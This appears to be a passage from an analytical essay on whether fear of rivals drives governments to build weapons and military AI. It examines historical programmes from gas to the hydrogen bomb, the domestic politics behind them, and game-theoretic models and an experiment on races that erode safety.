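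His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. The arrangement lasted about two centuries. Historians dispute how much the Japanese really forgot about guns, since many lords kept old matchlocks in their armouries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in steamships, showed what his cannon could do and promised to come back with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the government that emerged set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

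Japan's story also shows when the theory should hold. A government feels the compulsion strongly if it has a hostile and capable rival, the technology brings a large advantage, and there is no time to wait and copy it later. For two hundred years Japan met none of these conditions. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that the sea gave the Japanese a freedom that a people on the Asian steppe would never have had. Even after Perry, Japan had time to catch up, since it started very late and still defeated Russia in 1905.

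Wiblin also asked whether the theory fits present-day Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours and does not design its cities around the threat of a French invasion. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined a great deal, but thought it still works through domestic politics, where the claim that a country risks losing its position to an adversary can be very motivating. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the theory, because such a claim can move voters and ministers without being true, and the people who make it may benefit from being believed.

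Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested a related idea using data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about two centuries. They found that countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among several states than when a few states held most of it. They argue that owners of old technology lobby the government to block new technology that would hurt them, and that governments tend to give in unless serious foreign competitors make falling behind too dangerous. Milner and Solstad quote Stalin, who said in 1931, ten years before Germany invaded, that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten years or go under.

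The study supports the claim that rivalry speeds adoption in general. It is weaker evidence on weapons, because most of the twenty technologies are civilian and would have been worth having even without war. Milner and Solstad also say that they set out to explain worldwide waves of adoption, not why one country adopts faster than another. Finding out why a particular government built a particular weapon requires looking at that government's decision.

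### Four weapons that governments built and one that they gave up

In each of the five cases below, four things matter: what the government believed its rival was doing, what the rival was really doing, what the programme cost, and whether restraint was possible.

**German gas, 1915.** The German fear of French research that Scharre describes had some basis. French troops had used tear gas in 1914, as French police had before the war. But France had nothing like the chlorine that German troops released from thousands of cylinders near Ypres on 22 April 1915. German commanders had a more pressing motive, which was to break through the enemy trenches. Britain replied with chlorine at Loos five months later, and some of it drifted back over British soldiers. By the usual estimates, gas killed about 90,000 men in the war and injured more than a million.

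In a declaration of 1899, the main European powers had renounced projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, but German officials argued that the gas cylinders used at Ypres were not projectiles. The decision to use gas is a poor example of a well-meaning government under pressure. Germany was already fighting on other countries' soil, and its generals seem to have been driven more by the stalemate than by fear of French gas research. The theory of emulation fits the Allies much better, because they had not wanted gas but adopted it within months, thinking it too dangerous to be without it.

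**The atomic bomb, 1939–1945.** Sincere fear of a German bomb preceded the American programme. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that such research could lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project were refugees from Hitler and dreaded that he alone would have the bomb. But Germany's army had decided by 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. The American project cost about two billion dollars and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak.

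The Americans can't fairly be blamed for not knowing this. All three scope conditions held, since Germany was a greedy state, no inspector could visit it, and underestimating it might have been fatal. But in November 1944, American investigators who followed the army into Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. If fear of a German bomb had been all that sustained the project, it should have slowed down, but it continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that winter because his reason for being there had gone, and he is usually named as the only one who did so. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

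Fear of a rival can start a weapons programme without being what keeps it going. By late 1944 the Manhattan Project had other purposes, above all the war against Japan, and some of its leaders were already thinking about the Soviet Union. It also had what scholars of technology call momentum. As Dafoe explained to 80,000 Hours, a system gains inertia from the money and expertise people have already put into it. A government that begins a dangerous AI programme out of fear may therefore continue it largely unchanged, even if it later sees evidence that its rival is holding back.

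The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before most American officials expected it. Washington then had to decide whether to hurry to develop the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that nobody yet knew how to build. A committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against it that October, and most of its members warned that such a bomb "might become a weapon of genocide". Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed asking other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it. They thought other governments could probably detect a test that broke the pledge.

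On 31 January 1950 President Truman met three senior advisers for about seven minutes to discuss the hydrogen bomb. According to accounts of the meeting, he asked whether the Russians could build one, and when told they could, he said there was no choice. This case fits the five premises more closely than any other. Some of Truman's advisers thought the weapon a calamity, but he based his decision on what the Soviet Union might do. He was right about the Soviet Union, whose physicists had been working on the problem since before his decision. The United States tested a device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

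Andrei Sakharov, one of the physicists who built the Soviet bomb and later a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken an American pause for a trick or a sign of weakness, and he doubted that the Soviet Union would have held back in return. Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited safely even if the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb first. On his account, the Americans would have learned of the test and caught up soon afterwards. In the meantime they would have had a large stock of atomic bombs, the biggest of them some thirty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. If York was right, Truman faced a strong rival but neither of the other two conditions held, since the advantage was smaller than it seemed and there was time to wait.

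Domestic pressure, as well as fear of the Soviet Union, pushed Truman towards building the hydrogen bomb. The Air Force wanted it, leading members of Congress demanded it, and the physicist Edward Teller had been promoting it for years. Without that pressure, Truman might still have approved the bomb, or he might have found it harder to decide in a seven-minute meeting.

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. He did so without a treaty or a Soviet promise. American officials suspected that the Soviet Union had a programme but knew little about it, so premises 1 and 2 still held.

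Premise 3 was missing. Nixon's advisers had concluded that germs were too slow and unpredictable to be of much use to an army, and that nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack anyway. They also worried that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In the assurance game of the previous section, a government gets 2 if both sides arm and 0 if it holds back alone, and it needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back too. If holding back alone is worth 1.9, because the weapon adds almost nothing to the nuclear arsenal, the necessary confidence drops to about 9 per cent, so Nixon hardly had to trust the Soviet Union at all. The case proves that a state can leave a competition by itself, but the United States gave up little military advantage by doing so.

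Soviet leaders signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, and shortly afterwards began a secret programme that grew to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that pretended to make medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, the programme's second-in-command, who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites and saw how little was there.

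The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so a Soviet official who wanted to believe in a secret American programme could go on believing in it. Some people had good reason to want to, because the belief helped justify funding for their research. Soviet genetics had suffered for decades under an official doctrine that rejected it, and when the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov told the leadership in the early 1970s that the new biology had military uses, he was also winning money for his own science. It is still uncertain how many of the men who approved the Soviet programme really feared an American one. The record does show that the fear, where it existed, was unfounded, and that visible American restraint failed to remove it for over twenty years.

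The rival was doing roughly what the government feared in only one of the four programmes, the hydrogen bomb. This suggests that mistaken fear is enough to lead a government to build a weapon. It doesn't show that three in four such fears are false, because historians remember these cases for their drama and write little about fears that led to nothing.

### Services, contractors and elections

Many students of defence policy would explain the same history differently. They would say that armed services want the next version of what they already have, firms want contracts, officers and scientists want careers, and politicians want jobs in their districts and a reputation for strength, and that all of these groups use the foreign threat to win support for the programme.

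The United States cut back testing of the V-22 Osprey even though no rival was racing to build one. The Osprey is an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American servicemembers. One hazard was the "vortex ring state", in which a rotorcraft that descends too fast sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. The programme planned 103 tests of this effect but ran 33 under what government auditors called "schedule pressures", according to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. In April 2000 an Osprey entered this state and crashed, killing 19 people. The programme's manager explained that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing all the testing they could.

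The politics behind the deadline had little to do with any enemy. Dick Cheney, as Secretary of Defense, tried to cancel the Osprey from 1989 onwards because it cost too much. Members of Congress from the districts that built it were well organised, and Congress kept paying for it while the Soviet Union fell apart. The Pentagon made a similar mistake with the F-35 fighter, putting it into production before its first test flight. Frank Kendall, whose warning about less constrained rivals appears earlier, called this "acquisition malpractice".

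Neither aircraft disproves the argument from competition, which claims only that rivalry can make an institution reckless. But the Osprey's managers left out 70 tests with no apparent rival to fear, so a ministry that rushes an AI system into service may be doing so for reasons other than fear of China or Russia.

Elections, like funding deadlines, can drive weapons programmes. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a supposed "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown American officials that the United States was ahead, but Kennedy's administration still went on to build a huge missile force. Robert McNamara, his Secretary of Defense, said in 1967 that the force was larger than the country needed, because planners had insured against what the Soviet Union might build. Critics thought he had also feared what Congress and the Air Force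 would do to him if he asked for fewer missiles, which is compatible with his explanation.

The domestic explanation also has a weakness, because vested interests oppose new weapons as readily as they promote them. Milner and Solstad's theory rests on the observation that established groups usually resist new technology, and they cite an estimate that lobbying accounts for half of the variation in how fast it spreads. Cavalry officers, for example, did not welcome the tank, and pilots have not always welcomed drones. Domestic interests can therefore explain either a programme or its absence, unless somebody specifies in advance which interests will win. A foreign threat often decides which ones do. The two explanations are compatible in that fear of a rival increases the budget and domestic politics determines which weapons the money buys.

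A well-meaning legislature frightened by a rival's AI could pay for better defences, better testing or autonomous weapons. If it pays for autonomous weapons because a manufacturer has them to sell, rivalry explains why it spent the money but not why it chose the harmful programme.

### Talk of a race

Some critics think that talking about rivalry helps create it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, argued that the rhetoric of a race has its own dangers even if no race exists, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety, makes discussion between countries harder and may start an actual race. They preferred to present AI as a shared project for the common good.

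In the assurance game, a government holds back only if it thinks the chance of its rival's restraint is above two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 70 per cent therefore holds back. If the rival's officials then start making speeches about winning, and the government lowers its estimate to 60 per cent, it arms, though the officials may have meant only to impress their own finance ministry. Scharre thinks something like this is behind much American rhetoric, since people trying to hurry a slow bureaucracy are reluctant to describe the technology as unready. In 2018, for instance, Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official, called for more spending on AI, saying that there might be an AI arms race but "we're not yet in it", which a Chinese planner could easily have heard as a declaration of intent.

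*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines how talk of an AI race is used in the two leading countries. In the United States it has become the standard argument against regulating AI. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and in the same submission complained that state laws could undermine national security. Google also asked Washington to override state laws on the most advanced models. Abiri concludes that the race story survives because it frees companies from oversight and gives politicians a simple message.

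Abiri finds a milder version in China. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In 2023 the Chinese government published draft rules for generative AI that would have required a licence before release. The final version dropped that requirement but kept the controls on political content. Abiri admits that the evidence is more circumstantial here, because the government does not publish its deliberations. It may have relaxed the rules to get ahead of the Americans, or simply because it wanted economic growth.

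Abiri's evidence is about regulation, and mostly about companies. It shows that people with something to gain repeat the race story, which is a reason to check it. It doesn't show that the story is wrong, or that governments would compete less if those people stopped repeating it. Soviet physicists were working on the hydrogen bomb regardless of what American senators said on television. Rhetoric probably matters most when a rival is undecided and has little other evidence to judge by. That may be true much of the time with AI software, because outsiders can hardly observe it.

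Talk of an arms race does seem to sway voters. Earlier polls had asked Americans about autonomous weapons in the abstract and found wide opposition. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, varied the circumstances in two survey experiments for *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). People who heard that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons became significantly more willing to have the United States develop them too. They also became much more willing to see the weapons used if this would protect American troops.

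Opinion depends on more than fear of rivals. In another experiment on Americans, reported by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), the answers depended heavily on whether people believed that the machines would make more mistakes than weapons under human control. These two influences conflict in Robert Work's question about fast machines that make bad decisions. An experiment on it would have to tell people both that the rival has the weapon and that the weapon is worse than a human at choosing targets. Even then, a survey can only show that the argument about rivals persuades the public, which gives politicians who want a programme for other reasons a strong incentive to use it.

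### What it costs to come second

York's case for waiting on the hydrogen bomb also applies to AI, perhaps more strongly. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likens AI more to electricity or the combustion engine, which many countries used for many purposes, than to any single weapon. Technologies of this kind are hard for one country to keep to itself. If a country that is behind can copy the leader within months, coming second means a delay of only those months, so a government that takes time to test its systems loses very little.

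Abiri supports the point with measurements. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent in January 2024 and by 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On a mathematics test, the gap shrank from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. The United States had roughly ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China.

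Abiri gives several reasons why the money did not buy a lasting lead. Developers publish many of their models, researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and costs fall quickly, so followers pay much less than leaders did. DeepSeek spent about $6 million training a model comparable to one from OpenAI, while American companies had spent roughly $100 million, though DeepSeek's total costs were probably much higher. It used chips that the United States had restricted in order to hold China back.

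These figures stop in early 2025, and the gap that had closed by then could open again. Votes on a chat website also don't measure which side has the better drone swarm. An army needs things it can't download, including secure equipment, data from its own sensors, and soldiers who know what the software can't do.

A more serious reply is that a short lead may be enough. Abiri accepts that if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, giving up safeguards to get it might be rational. For most military AI, such benefits seem unlikely. A country whose targeting software is six months behind its rival's will fight somewhat less well if war breaks out in that time. But a cyber agent that finds flaws nobody else knows about could use them at once, and its owner might keep the access it gained long after the rival had built an equally good agent. Advocates of a race to superintelligence expect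 a similar but much larger advantage, and if they are right, a country that fell behind could not recover by copying the technology later.

Other writers accept that inventions spread but don't think this makes coming second a small disadvantage, because a country can have a technology without using it well. Ding and Dafoe (2023) say in *Engines of power* that the deepest military effects of technical change have arguably come from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, rather than from narrower ones such as the aircraft carrier. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of a later book by Jeffrey Ding, applies this idea to the United States and China. It says an economic contest between them would depend more on how well each country spreads AI through its economy "over many decades" than on who produces a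 new system first.

History suggests how much a country can lose by falling behind in technology. Scharre notes that in 1790 China had about a third of the world's manufacturing and India about a quarter. By 1900 China's share had fallen to 6 per cent and India's to less than 2, while Europe had 62 per cent and was using its wealth to take over most of the world. Steam engines were no secret, but Europe industrialised while China and India, for various reasons including colonial rule, did not, and they suffered enormously as a result.

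This argument supports taking AI seriously but not rushing any particular weapon, because a loss that builds up over decades gives a government time to test a targeting system for another year. The government would do better to worry about its schools, its power stations and whether its officers understand the software they already have. Premise 3 is therefore true of AI as a whole over a long period, and perhaps of cyber agents over a short one. It is doubtful for most autonomous weapons, though a defence minister who has just watched a rival's military parade may not make these distinctions.

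### How to tell foreign causes from domestic ones

Dafoe noticed that scholars who study technology up close, in workshops and committee rooms, nearly always conclude that individuals and their ideas made the difference, while those who compare whole societies over centuries tend to conclude that people had little choice. He thinks each group is seeing something real. Wars are rare, so historians who study the meetings seldom see competition force anyone to do anything. They see people who have learned to expect it, and Dafoe admitted that these people could equally be described as believers in an ideology of military greatness. We can't tell which description is right from a speech about a rival, or even from a sincere memoir.

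Changes in the threat are more informative. If a programme exists because of a rival, it should shrink when the government learns that the rival has stopped or never started. The Manhattan Project did not shrink in late 1944, when American officials learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and the Osprey aircraft programme continued after 1989 as the Cold War ended. The timing of contracts is also informative, because a rival's decisions would not follow American manufacturers' production schedules. The political scientist James Kurth observed in the early 1970s that American aircraft manufacturers tended to receive a big new contract at about the time their existing production line was running out of work.

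Another approach is to compare countries. If fear is the main cause, states with dangerous neighbours should build autonomous weapons even if they have little arms industry, and safe states with large arms industries should build few. If the industry is the main cause, the pattern should be the reverse. The two causes are hard to separate, however, because a country that has been in danger for a long time usually ends up with an arms industry, as Israel and South Korea have.

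The best evidence would be what officials told each other in private before they decided. The advice of Oppenheimer's committee stayed secret for about a quarter of a century. Historians could then see that Truman had received a serious proposal for restraint and had rejected it because of what he thought the Russians could do. For military AI, the equivalent would be an intelligence estimate of a rival's swarm or cyber programme, the options that officials drew up in response, and a record of what they did when the next estimate came out lower. Governments hold such papers today and will not release them for decades. Until then, outsiders have to work with budgets, contract dates and public statements. The public statements are the easiest to find, but they are also the ones officials have the most reason to shape.

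## How competition can lower safety

Premise 4 is that moving faster means taking less care. A government that builds a weapon because it fears a rival could still build it carefully, but rivals may each give up safeguards to keep pace with one another. They can then all end up running more risk than any of them wanted, which is known as a race to the bottom on safety.

Researchers have studied such races mostly with mathematical models. They assume that safety reduces speed or performance (premise 4), and calculate how much safety rivals will sacrifice. This assumption may not hold for weapons, because an army also suffers if its weapons fail.

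### A race in which the fastest team wins

Most later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; published in a journal in 2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level that reflects its talent and money, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and only its safety level affects the chance of disaster. If the winner chose 0.3, there is a 30 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster that would ruin every team equally.

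How much safety a team will give up depends on its enmity, which measures how bad it considers a rival's safe victory. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, enmity is 1, and one team leads by 0.2. The laggard would rather win at any safety level above 0 than lose, since losing is worth nothing to it. To stay ahead, the leader must lower its own safety to 0.2, where the laggard could match its score only by dropping to 0. The leader then wins, with a four in five chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, losing to a safe rival is worth something, so the laggard will not lower its safety as far and the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4. In general, the winner's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

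Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the average risk when capabilities fall at random between 0 and some maximum μ (mu). For *n* teams with enmity *e*, it is

1 − μ / [*e*(*n* + 1)],

as long as μ is no larger than *e*. With both at 1, the risk is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. Extra teams raise it because the best two are then likely to be closer together, and a small lead pays for little safety.

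These figures depend on the extreme assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In real weapons programmes, research involves luck, and a country that is slightly behind often finishes first.

### Decisiveness and enmity between states

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model and apply it to states. State *i* has capability *xᵢ* and chooses safety *sᵢ* between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is

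*kᵢ* = *xᵢ* − *sᵢ*.

Better performance makes victory likelier but not certain:

P(*i* wins) = exp(*mkᵢ*) / [exp(*mkᵢ*) + exp(*mkⱼ*)].

The number *m* measures decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead in capability turns into victory. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A side with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 60 per cent of the time at *m* = 4 and 73 per cent at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the older model.

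The winner then puts the technology into use. With probability *s* this goes well, and otherwise a disaster strikes both states and leaves them with 0. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − η if its rival does, where η (eta) is enmity. Its expected payoff is therefore

*sᵢ* · P(*i* wins) + (1 − η) · *sⱼ* · P(*j* wins).

The first part is the chance that the state wins and avoids disaster. The second is the chance that its rival wins and avoids disaster, multiplied by how much the state values that outcome.

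A state can have high enmity without wishing anyone harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues give two sources for it. States may already be bitter rivals, as the United States and Germany were during the race for the atomic bomb, or the technology may be so powerful that losing the race would badly damage a state's security. The second source is premise 3 in another form. If a technology brings only a modest advantage, enmity is low even between hostile states. For example, the paper says states are unlikely to cut many corners on safety to build a next-generation fighter jet or tank. Most military AI seems closer to the fighter jet than to the atomic bomb.

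### Two equal rivals

When states know each other's capability, the model has no neat solution for most values of *m*, so Emery-Xu and colleagues solve it by computer. But the case of two equally capable states that know they are equal can be solved by hand. The worked example below uses their formulas but is not a result from the paper.

Each state wins half the time. If one of them raises its safety slightly, its victories become more likely to end well, and it wins half the time, so it gains ½ for each unit of safety. It also wins less often. The formula for victory implies that its chance of winning falls by *m*/4 per unit. Each victory that passes to the rival costs it *s* and gives it back (1 − η)*s*, a net loss of η*s*. The state stops adding safety when the gain equals the loss:

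½ = (*m*/4) · η · *s*, so *s* = 2/(*m*η),

with a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

| Decisiveness *m* | Enmity η | Safety each state chooses | Risk of disaster | Each state's expected payoff | Payoff if both chose full safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

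The last two columns show the race to the bottom. In the first row, both states would get twice as much if both chose full safety. But if they did, either could cut its own safety to 0.9, win 60 per cent of the time and raise its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.54. The rival would follow, and neither would have a reason to stop cutting until both reached 0.5. The second row differs only in that losing is half as bad. There, the same cut would lower the state's payoff from 0.75 to about 0.74, so both keep full safety.

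The formula 2/(*m*η) also fits the paper's own result for very decisive races. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that as *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches its lead divided by enmity. Equal states have no lead, so their safety approaches 0, as does 2/(*m*η).

The direction of the model's effects should apply to real races, as should the way decisiveness and enmity multiply each other. The percentages are not forecasts, because the model measures safety and capability in the same units and nobody knows how many units of either a real targeting system has. A very decisive race is safe if the states hardly mind losing, and a race between bitter enemies is safe if small leads count for little.

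In this model, each state's best level of safety also rises and falls with its rival's. If one of the states in the first row stops caring about safety and drops from 0.5 to 0, the other's best response is to cut its own safety to about 0.32. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar result when they assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. A democracy racing an autocracy then chooses less safety than it would against another democracy. These results support Frank Kendall's worry about less constrained rivals, provided he identified those rivals correctly.

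So far only the winner's safety has mattered. That suits a race to build one decisive system, but two opposing armies will both field their weapons, and either side's could malfunction. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also consider the case where the loser's safety matters. Each state then receives only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. If both states' safety counts equally, the risk in the first row rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and in the second from 0 to 25 per cent. For weapons that both sides deploy, moderate enmity may be enough to make states start cutting safety.

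### What rivals know about each other

States are more likely to arm when a rival is hard to assess, but the effect on safety is less simple. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that information about a rival's capability can either ease or intensify a race, depending on what the state learns.

If the states learn that they are far apart in capability, both take more care. The leader is likely to win anyway, and the laggard sees that cutting safety would probably not be enough. If they learn that they are close, both cut safety, because a small cut could decide the race. The third row of the table shows this for equal states, where the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If one state instead leads by 0.39 in capability and both know it, the same equations give a safety level of 0.75 for the leader and 0.5 for the laggard. The leader wins four times in five, and the risk of disaster falls to 30 per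 cent.

When states know only their own capability, a weak state assumes that it is probably behind and takes risks, while a strong one assumes that it is ahead and is careful. Whether this secrecy is more dangerous than open knowledge depends on the decisiveness of the race, *m*. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9, open knowledge is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and riskier when it is above. In very decisive races, secrecy produces a reckless winner only if both states are weak, whereas open knowledge produces one whenever they are close in capability, which is more common. Armstrong and colleagues had concluded that information increases the danger, but they modelled a race with the maximum decisiveness.

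Emery-Xu and colleagues support their argument with examples from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. Instead his boast fed the fear of a missile gap and the American build-up that followed, although by 1961 the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles and the United States had 40. The researchers suggest that the build-up might have been avoidable if the Soviet Union had revealed its real strength. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed Washington that a rival it had underestimated was slightly ahead, and the Americans hurried their own satellite into orbit within four months.

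These cases fit the model, but they would also fit simpler accounts in which states speed up when they feel behind. The paper classes each case as high or low risk without measuring how much either side cut its safety work. The missile race mainly produced more missiles, which is a different danger from reduced safety work.

The paper's account of the atomic bomb is more useful on decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew whether extra effort would bring victory closer, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough that American officials could predict when a bomb would be ready, and money and secrecy followed. That summer the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it almost certainly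 would not, but some of them remained uneasy until the first test. The race with Germany was over by then, so it cannot explain why they accepted the remaining risk.

If the model is right, governments should welcome openness about technologies whose payoff is still uncertain, which probably include most military AI. They also have reason to doubt anyone who promises that the next small lead will be decisive. Governments act on how decisive they believe a lead to be, so exaggerated claims can make them cut safety even in a race that small leads will not decide.

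### When the laggard deploys early

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose once. Real governments can also wait, learn more about a weapon and deploy it later. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models this choice. Each of two states is at one of three levels of knowledge and has some chance of moving up in every period. It can wait, or deploy a version of the technology no more powerful than its knowledge allows. The most powerful version it can deploy is riskier than a weaker one it understands better, though a state at the top level can deploy without risk. A disaster hurts both states, and each would rather lose the race than suffer one.

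A laggard has a reason to deploy early if enmity is high and its inferior technology still has a fair chance of winning. If such a laggard catches up, the risk falls, because it now knows more and can use a technology of the same power more safely. A laggard waits if it has little chance of winning or could live with losing. For these laggards, catching up makes the race dangerous, because they then have something worth deploying. The authors compare this to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is hopelessly behind gives up and one who is level runs honestly, but one who is slightly behind may take a short cut across the grass.

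This seems to contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues, who find close races more dangerous. The results differ mainly because one model lets states wait and the other doesn't. If evenly matched states choose only once, either could win everything by giving up a little safety. If they can wait, each has a good chance of winning later with a technology it understands. Armies usually buy weapons in successive versions over many years, which is closer to the model with waiting. But a government that expects a war next spring can't wait, so its position is closer to the single choice.

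Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and each use of the most powerful version available carries some chance of disaster. If that chance is above about 20 per cent, both states hold off, and if the laggard draws level they use only the weaker version. If it is below about 17 per cent, both use the most powerful version at every stage. Reducing the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make each use safer but disaster more likely overall, because both states would start using the most powerful version. Reducing it from 21 to 1 or 2 per cent would lower the total risk.

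The paper applies this to autonomous weapons, which major powers have hesitated to field partly because they fear mistakes that no human would be there to stop. A modest improvement in reliability could persuade them to field the weapons while much of the danger remains. That is a reason to keep testing after the first improvements, not to stop making them. When enmity is high and states would deploy the weapons anyway, safety research is more likely to reduce the total risk.

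### More rivals, and rivals who can slow down

Two recent papers model companies, so their results apply only partly to governments. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Some of the remedies do not suit states. Letting firms merge, for example, has no equivalent for the American and Chinese armed forces.

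Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, written after the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment and see what the other does. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which firms respond to the current position and not to past conduct. If the risk is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. If it is moderate, racing and restraint are both possible. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm would rather pause than share a disaster.

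The authors think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, a military technology that could ruin both countries might restrain them without a treaty, while one that threatened only moderate damage would not. But this restraint depends on each side seeing what the other is doing. It is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds, and armed forces hide far more than companies do.

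### An experiment with paid players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a technology race, rather than modelling calculating players. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and told each to act for a company in the race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

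If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit in that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

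Before collecting the data, the researchers registered two main predictions, and both failed. Players with a maximum risk of 90 per cent did not play more safely than those with 60 per cent, and players who had chosen riskier gambles in an earlier task did not play Unsafe more often. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time from the second round on, compared with about 56 per cent in the other two groups.

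The rules may partly explain why even a 90 per cent maximum risk did not frighten people more. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize and carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. The temptation to make one Unsafe move was strong in every group.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient was 0.607 (*p* = 0.002). For a player whose own last move was Safe, this multiplies the odds of an Unsafe move by about 1.8, so someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65 per cent of the time. In the statistical model the researchers had registered in advance, the effect was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for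 significance (*p* = 0.057).

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed.

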